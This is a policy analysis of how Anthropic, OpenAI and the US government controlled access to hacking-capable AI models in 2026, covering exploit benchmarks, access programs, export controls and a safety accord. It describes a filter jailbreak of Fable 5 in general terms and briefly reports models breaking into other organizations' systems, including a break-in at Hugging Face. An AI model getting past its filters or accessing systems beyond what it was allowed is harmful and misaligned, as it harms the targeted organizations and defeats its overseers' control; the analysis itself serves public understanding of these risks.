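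## How Anthropic and OpenAI chose who got their hacking-capable models, spring 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to organizations it had picked. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards to control the most dangerous capabilities. No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. Just Security welcomed the decision but found it alarming that the government had to rely on a company's goodwill.

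### What Anthropic measured

The case for withholding Claude Mythos Preview rested mainly on Anthropic's own tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could already use. One test started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The exploits ran in a stand-alone version of the engine, so an attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other defenses to take over a computer.

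A second test covered about 1,000 open-source projects. Each model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the code, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 1 or 2 about 250 to 275 times and level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached level 1 or 2 595 times and level 5 ten times, each time on fully patched software.

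Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but it was far better at using a bug to take control of a program. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this skill was one of the main reasons for the limited release. The gap looked smaller on CyberGym, an older test of exploiting real flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

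The researchers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find an unknown security flaw. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for exploits overnight and had working ones the next morning.

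Outsiders could check little of this in April. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. It published cryptographic hashes of some of those details, which will let others confirm later what the company had found. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if that rate held for the rest, they had found more than 1,000 critical flaws. But Anthropic sends the flaws that look most severe to its reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical.

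Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 22 security flaws after scanning the browser with Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview then identified 271 in a later version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not account for the whole difference.

### What the UK institute's tests add

The best independent evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Mythos Preview fully took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The model was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more would probably get further. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version took over the same network in 6 of 10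 attempts and a second network, which includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. Both simulations begin with the attacker already inside a small, undefended network, so they are good evidence that the model can attack poorly protected organizations but weak evidence about well-protected ones.

Anthropic's lead did not last long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April. It scored 71.4 percent on AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had reported 73 percent for Mythos Preview earlier in April. GPT-5.5 also completed the first network simulation, in 2 of 10 attempts at first and 3 of 10 in AISI's later report.

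Yet OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public, with filters on hacking requests, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. The companies disagreed about how well filters work. On April 14, OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that its safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for stronger models. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a model like Mythos. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new filters.

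### AISLE's test with smaller models

AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, doubted that the work required a model like Mythos. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company took the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to smaller, cheaper models. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which Mythos Preview had used to take full control of a machine over a network. All eight models spotted it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model worked it out in full.

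After a reader objected that one of the models also reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD code, AISLE ran six models three times on each version.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognized the corrected code as safe | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Explained in full |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Missed; called the code robust |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Missed |
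| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Explained in part |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Explained for the most part |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Missed |

The models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code. A model that reports a flaw both before and after the repair has not shown that it understands the flaw. Fort conceded that the prompt had probably made the models more likely to report one. Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* also pointed out the false alarms and objected that AISLE had already done the hardest part by isolating the code. A mistake is much easier to find in one function than in a million lines. Fort agreed that the test did not show that small models could find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish.

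The small models also did not match Mythos Preview at building the exploit. The FreeBSD flaw left room for about 300 bytes of the attacker's data, and the attack needed more than 1,000. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 network requests. None of the other models proposed this when AISLE described the problem to them. Several proposed different solutions, which AISLE did not test.

AISLE's record is better evidence than this test. Since mid-2025 its system, which uses models from several developers, has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, in over 30 projects. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that some small open-weight models did well in a later test, in which the company ran known flaws and patched code through an automated scanner. So expert teams could already find many flaws without Mythos Preview. Withholding it made more difference to people who lacked that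 expertise, and to anyone who wanted finished exploits.

### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic called its access program Project Glasswing. The first group included Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other, unnamed organizations also received the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

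In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the opposition to security concerns and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations, about twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed, after what it described as several weeks of close work with the government and others.

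The new members were based in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries poorly represented in the first group, such as power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

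OpenAI began planning its program before Mythos. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced the idea in December 2025, and its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a pilot that began two months later. On April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyze compiled software without its source code. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4 percent on AISI's expert tasks, well below Mythos Preview, so OpenAI was giving far more people access to a weaker model.

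Individuals could prove their identity on a website, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative (SecureWorld, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, 2026). Only the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber. The table compares the terms Anthropic and OpenAI announced that spring.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who was eligible | Organizations that build or maintain critical software; open-source maintainers could apply | Individual defenders and security teams; for GPT-5.4-Cyber, vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers |
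| Vetting | Anthropic chose the members; those added in June had to meet security requirements that it did not describe | Identity checks, partly automated; further proof of defensive work for higher tiers |
| Uses | Finding flaws in members' own and open-source software, testing finished programs, protecting devices, simulated attacks | Defensive programming, security education and research; no data theft, malware, or destructive or unauthorized testing |
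| What users owed | To share information and good practice with other members where they could | To follow OpenAI's usage policies and, from June 1, to use phishing-resistant logins for the most permissive models |
| Financial help | Up to $100 million in usage credits, then $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output | $10 million in credits for selected teams |

Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned. Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

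Both companies wanted to see what users did with the models. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers whose agreements barred it from keeping their data, since it could not monitor them for misuse. Anthropic required participants in its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain data. That program at first loosened the filters only on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6 Anthropic extended it to newer Mythos models, divided it into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Security professionals on any paid plan can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, so Anthropic's system has become much like OpenAI's.

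### The breach on the first day

Reuters reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). The group guessed where Anthropic hosted the model, using details of its past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. They had used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for hacking, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report on April 21. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems.

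David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also assumed that China had the model, but his only argument was that if a random online group could get in, China could too. His first point is stronger. Each new member gives more defenders the model but also adds employees and contractors who could leak it. A leak could end the defenders' head start.

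### Should companies decide alone?

By June, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had the model from the start, while competing security companies that weren't selected had no access. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named as a recipient. Anthropic also gave access to Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in developing AI models.

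The developers also profit from selective access, because it lets them sell a model they consider too dangerous for the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" while OpenAI was preparing its own restricted model.

Uneven coverage may matter more than commercial advantage. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), noted that federal agencies and infrastructure operators appeared less involved than technology companies. Glasswing did not cover software that the government builds for itself. The AI developers also lacked classified intelligence on which systems foreign hackers were targeting. The June expansion brought in more infrastructure but did not solve the other two problems.

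A hospital that gets access may still be unable to use the model. It needs staff who can run the model and install fixes without shutting down equipment, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. Credits help with the cost but don't supply the staff. Anthropic later added $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

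The criteria were also hard for applicants to see. Anthropic explained in June that it looked for organizations where an attack could be catastrophic, but it did not publish its estimates or announce a way to appeal. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised objective checks, but it still decided which evidence of trustworthiness counted and who reached the highest tiers. Identity checks cannot establish what applicants will do with an exploit.

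The best argument for letting companies choose who gets access is speed. Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and GPT-5.5 matched it about two weeks after the announcement. If Anthropic had waited for agencies to agree on a list of recipients, defenders could have lost much of their head start. This argument was weaker by June, because Anthropic had had two months to publish its criteria and doing so would not have delayed anyone's access.

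Developers also know their models best. Anthropic's researchers discovered what Mythos Preview could do before any agency had a reason to ask, and a developer can watch for misuse, tighten a filter or close an account within hours. But knowing a model does not help a developer identify which water utilities most need protection. To combine both kinds of knowledge, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt proposed that the National Cyber Director and the National Security Council lead an interagency task force to identify where access would help most. The government would then negotiate agreements with developers, and the companies' own programs would continue.

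The liability argument is less settled. A developer whose model helps attackers risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it has reason to be careful about whom it admits. If an agency ordered it to admit someone who then attacked a hospital, it would be unclear who should pay for the damage. But a developer has more to lose by admitting a bad user than by refusing a good one, because a utility that suffers a break-in for lack of the model would have a hard time suing anyone.

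Government control also risks favoritism. A US export restriction led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* then warned that officials could use such restrictions as political leverage over companies.

### Two proposals for choosing who gets access

IAPS had published a method for these decisions ten months before Glasswing. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends "differential access", shaping access to AI so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The developer first assesses what the model can do and identifies the security problem to solve. It then rates possible users by how securely they could handle the model and how much society depends on them, and chooses among three approaches.

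| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Early access and financial incentives for companies that build security tools for infrastructure |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk capabilities | Vetted users, under monitoring | Exploit writing for a large number of security researchers, or early tools for a small group of major defenders |
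| Deny by Default | The highest-risk capabilities | A select few; at the extreme, only the developer and governments | A government or other operator runs simulated attacks for organizations that never receive the model |

OpenAI's program fits Manage Access. Glasswing's members resemble the small group of major defenders in that approach, but Anthropic's refusal to release the model more widely is closer to Deny by Default.

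The method tends to put the weakest defenders last. Users generally have to be more secure to receive more capable models, so a rural hospital with no security staff will score badly however much its patients depend on it. The last example in the table offers a way around this, because the hospital would receive a list of its weaknesses without having to guard the model, though it would still need someone to fix them.

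IAPS wrote its method for developers and left the choice to them. Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal to replace private choice with public rules, called "Responsible Advanced Access". Its four authors all work for the cable and internet company Comcast. They modeled the idea on coordinated disclosure, which also began without agreed rules, and wanted a public debate to balance the "equities" of everyone affected. Their framework would answer five questions:

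1. Who is eligible? Organizations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, or whose technology puts them in a special position to make important findings. The criteria and the application process should be public.
2. What do participants have to do? Keep the model secure, test in a structured way, share lessons promptly and coordinate with others in their field.
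3. How does access expand? In phases, so that repairs can begin before more people have the model.
4. Who convenes and coordinates? Existing bodies could, such as a national advisory committee on telecommunications or the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
5. Who defines the rules? The rules should cover permitted uses, what counts as misuse, who enforces them and the penalties.

Comcast would have a good chance of qualifying under the first answer, and Glasswing's first group covered its industry poorly. Its employees therefore have an interest in the outcome, but public criteria would also help its competitors and smaller operators. The authors do not want new licensing. They acknowledge that early access requires developers to pay for oversight and infrastructure operators to pay for faster repairs, and they suggest that governments may have to cover part of these costs.

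The proposal's fifth answer lists what the rules should contain but not who would write them. The proposal also covers only access for defense. It has no procedure for cases where an intelligence agency wants temporary exclusive use of a model's hacking skills but the agencies that protect hospitals and utilities want to share them.

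## How the US government came to influence model releases, June to December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, the same day Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing. The order invited AI developers to let federal agencies test their most capable models early and help choose who else would get them. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to bar every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models, without asking for the company's agreement. Since then people have argued about how voluntary the testing arrangement can be while the government can still use that power.

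On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had given federal agencies some tasks similar to those in his own later order. According to the consulting firm EY, the administration announced on May 5, 2026, that CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, had signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release. A draft of the new order, which Politico published on May 22, would have given the government 90 days with each covered model. A consultant cited by the trade news site PPC Land said Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. The version he signed allows up to 30 days.

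### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3 gave the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up the arrangements. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISI.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark, a set of tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, and for a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other defense officials. The wording leaves unclear whether the determination applies to the threshold, individual models or both. The officials consulted have no vote. Treasury and Commerce help design the process,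 but the director does not have to consult them about a determination. Under the VEP, by contrast, the NSA needs the agreement of other agencies, or at least a majority of them, to keep a disputed flaw secret.

There are plausible reasons to keep the tests secret. A published benchmark could reveal which defenses the NSA knows how to break, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a developer that disagrees with a result may have no way to check the test behind it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA set the threshold at the level of GPT-5.5 or of Mythos 5.

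Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework in three parts. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. The developer has to start the process, because the clause gives agencies no power to demand a model.

Second, the developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". For example, a developer that planned to give a model to power companies on October 1 could give it to the government on September 1. Public release may be much later, and the order sets no limit on how long the power companies could have the model before everyone else. The order also has no procedure for a model that does badly in the tests. Officials could warn the developer, but the clause does not let them stop the release.

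The second part mentions confidentiality, security and limits on use but leaves the details to the framework, including whether the NSA may spend its 30 days looking for flaws it could exploit. If it may, the intelligence side of the government gets a head start over the hospitals and utilities that would use the same model for defense.

Third, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The White House had already tried to influence such a choice in April, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more companies. The clause provides no way to break a deadlock, and an organization that both sides reject has nowhere to appeal.

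The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few such organizations were in Glasswing's first group. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for the expanded services.

Clause (c) provides that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials keep the powers they have under other laws, which Section 5 of the order expressly preserves. Section 5 also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the NSA for designating its model, nor could a utility sue for access.

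According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model were too narrow, or if 30 days were too short to find the risks. Developers that take part may face probing questions about how they built and trained their models. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details about the most capable models, which would make those systems more attractive to hackers.

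### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce made the government's first major intervention after the order without using Section 3. The benchmark and the framework were not due for another seven weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders |
| Friday, June 12 | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
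| Tuesday, June 16 | Alex Stamos, organizer of an open letter against the controls, says Anthropic still does not know how to get them lifted |
| Friday, June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
| Tuesday, June 30 | Commerce ends the controls |
| Wednesday, July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

The directive covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's noncitizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for Americans too. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

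The government did not publish the letter or explain it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* cited press reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had issued it. According to the article, the most likely legal basis was a power to tell a company privately that it needs an export license. Commerce had used this power fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never this broadly.

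Most of what is known about the reason comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models in its data centers. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic classed Amazon's jailbreak, or method of getting past the filters, as minor. Fable 5's filters block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for flaws. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin and had made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak is minor if it unlocks only ambiguous requests or those in the safety margin. A more serious one unlocks a specific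 harmful behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors.

Anthropic also tried the tasks on other models, and its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could check it because they could use the same models. The result shows that the bypass gave an attacker little that was not already available. It does not show that Haiku is as capable as Fable 5.

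Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for the AI security startup Corridor, came to the same conclusion. In his letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, he described Mythos-class models as very good at finding and weaponizing flaws, but not uniquely so. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that the dangerous skill was searching something as large as the Linux kernel for hours and then writing complete exploit chains. Amazon did not claim to have gotten Fable 5 to do this.

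His other main objection was to the procedure. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a Boeing plane, he said, Boeing knows why and what it has to fix. Anthropic had no written standard to meet. He called the action "vibes-based regulation" and thought most commercial American models would fail the standard Commerce seemed to be applying to Fable 5.

Stamos overstated part of his case. He said GPT-5.5 would write full exploit chains without refusing, but in OpenAI's own example the model refused to write an ordinary user a single exploit for React2Shell. He also saw "no possible national security argument" for the controls, but one is easy to make. Three days after the launch, officials learned of a hole in the filters that kept the public from using the strongest hacking capabilities then available. They could not have known at once whether the hole was narrow. A short halt would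 have given them time to find out, and any exploits users made without one could not have been recalled.

That argument supports pausing Fable 5 for a few days. It does not explain why the government also withdrew Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had its hacking skills without the cyber filters and so gained nothing new from a way around Fable 5's filters. It also does not explain a ban based on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same method. Commerce may have had other evidence that it could not disclose, but without any explanation, outsiders could not tell whether it did or had made a mistake.

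The silence also encouraged suspicion about the government's motives. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting the company. Stamos considered whether officials had overreacted to something they did not fully understand or had used Amazon's report as an excuse to punish a company they disliked, and the known facts are consistent with either explanation.

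The controls also hurt defenders, who lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks or more, and customers who had begun to rely on the models. Stamos thought the damage was small only because Fable 5 was so new. If the government had pulled Opus 4.8, he said, systems would have failed at companies around the world. He expected businesses, especially foreign ones, to keep an open-weight model as a backup in case the government cut off an American one. If they do, more of the world's AI use will move to models that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

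### How Anthropic got the models back

Instead of suing, Anthropic negotiated, working with the government and Amazon to review the report. It then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for the controls was weaker than their breadth suggested.

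The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26. Four days later, Commerce lifted all the controls after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. It is unclear whether the new filter, CAISI's tests, the evidence about other models or pressure from industry led the government to lift the controls. After they ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when the other Glasswing members, in the US and abroad, would get Mythos 5.

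When Anthropic announced that the models were coming back, it also made several commitments to the government. It promised designated agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' filters. It also promised to assign staff to help with the tests, provide computing power for government research and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Some of these commitments continued work begun nearly two years earlier. The timing suggests that the controls may also have helped the government get more cooperation, although Anthropic presented the commitments as voluntary.

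The company argued that the industry needed an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, because governments had no standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that scores four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
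- how easily someone could find or obtain it

Amazon's method would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, and probably low on the second, since it unlocked routine work on individual flaws. Anthropic has not published scores for it. The draft has an advantage over a rule against any bypass. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model immune to jailbreaks. If so, such a rule would let the government withdraw any model at any time.

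But officials would be judging the developers' products by a standard the developers wrote. A company might also rate a jailbreak as minor because a rival's model can do the same thing, even if both models are too dangerous. Stamos suggested a simpler rule of acting only when a model can produce complete working exploit chains, because finding individual flaws had already become easy.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

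On June 26, the day the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a limited group at the government's request. Officials cleared the model for a broad launch in July.

As in Section 3, a small group got the model before the public did. But the process for carrying out Section 3 was not due for another five weeks, so the government was not yet required to have a benchmark or a threshold. It is unclear which test results prompted the request or what had changed by July. CAISI is a likely source of evidence, because OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the government its major models before and after release.

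| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Commerce, by an order to Anthropic | OpenAI agreed to a government request; officials later cleared the broad launch |
| On what evidence | Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's filters | Unclear |
| By what criteria | No written standard | Unclear; the threshold under Section 3 was not yet due |
| With what appeal | No known procedure short of a lawsuit | No order to appeal |
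| With what result | Both models off for everyone, then restored in stages | A limited preview, then a broad launch |

A request to delay a launch does much less damage than a recall. Nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6, so a delay of a few weeks did not break anything, while Anthropic's customers lost a service they were already using. Few people outside OpenAI therefore had reason to complain or ask for the evidence.

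Neither company was in a good position to resist. Stamos thought that a lawsuit might be Anthropic's only option but that the company would not want one just before selling shares to the public. OpenAI had received no formal order to challenge in court. It could have launched GPT-5.6 anyway, but two weeks earlier Commerce had taken a competitor's models off the market within hours.

### The unpublished August framework

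On August 3 and 4, just after the deadline in the executive order, the White House met with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to review the framework, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev 2026). As in the order, companies can submit advanced models for government testing, there is a group of trusted partners, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered. Goryachev describes the 30-day window as running up to public release, but in the order it runs up to release to trusted partners, a difference that could add weeks to a launch.

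The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It leaves out open-weight models, whose release is the hardest to reverse. A voluntary American framework would probably not bring in Chinese developers anyway, but it could have offered American companies a review before they published weights.

The limit is practical because giving trusted partners a head start makes sense only if the developer can keep everyone else out, which it can't do once the weights are published. Testing before publication would still be useful, since hospitals and utilities could learn from the results how long they had before attackers got the same skills.

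The framework also lacks a clear definition of the frontier. The order defines a covered model by a classified threshold, so a developer has to ask whether its model qualifies. The four companies at the August meeting know whom to ask, but a smaller developer with an unusually good hacking model might not realize that it needs to ask.

In mid-October, Conner raised two other open questions: who had access to the framework, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second matters a great deal to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has produced the best independent measurements of what these models can do. If the framework denied the institute access to models until American agencies had finished with them, the public would lose a source of evidence when people most need it. The US benchmark is classified, so it could not replace the institute's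 measurements.

### The September order and accord

On September 29, Trump signed another executive order and an agreement with the industry. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. The new term, "super intelligence", here means AI in general, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. The order did not affect who gets a model.

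The agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed a series of incidents in which developers' own models broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. The text is short, a page of commitments and a page of signatures. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

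1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

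The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and to keep their models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways". The second commitment covers accidents such as OpenAI's summer break-in at Hugging Face, but not deliberate hacking by users who have permission to use the model, which is the problem that trusted access is supposed to manage. None of the four layers sets out who should receive a model first, how long others should wait or what the government may do with early access.

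The outside auditor could still affect releases indirectly. If an auditor found that a company's filters failed, the board committee would have a reason to delay a launch and a record to show officials. In the Fable 5 case, such a record might have helped Commerce judge within hours how serious Amazon's finding was.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It creates no legal duties, although it leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

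The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools and would soon name a new official to lead AI policy. He did not name any board members. Such a board could become where agencies argue over access, or it could have no role in individual releases.

### Releases in the fall

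The government took part in at least one major release that fall. It was among the first, along with private companies, to test the full hacking skills of OpenAI's Astra. The order would have let the government start up to 30 days before the companies, so a joint start would be consistent with it. But OpenAI could have arranged the same tests under its older agreement with CAISI, and because the threshold for covered models is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA treated Astra as one.

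A government role is even harder to see in the season's two other access decisions, Anthropic's October expansion of its Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's November launch of GPT-6 Cyber. In each case the company announced the terms. Under Section 3, agencies could have helped choose the users beforehand, or the companies could have chosen alone, as they did in the spring. The announcements would have looked much the same either way.

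### Is this licensing in practice?

Conner called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the headline of his October article, but the administration describes it as cooperation. On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

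A licensing system requires a developer to get permission before it acts and penalizes it for acting without permission. Section 3 is not licensing by that definition, because a developer can ignore it and release a model without breaking any rule. The accord is even further from licensing, because it gives the government no role in a release.

The June controls on Anthropic fit the definition much better. If Just Security is right about the legal basis, the letter imposed an actual license requirement, though only for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so for 18 days it needed the government's permission to offer either model to anybody. The June 26 approval worked like a license for a list of named customers.

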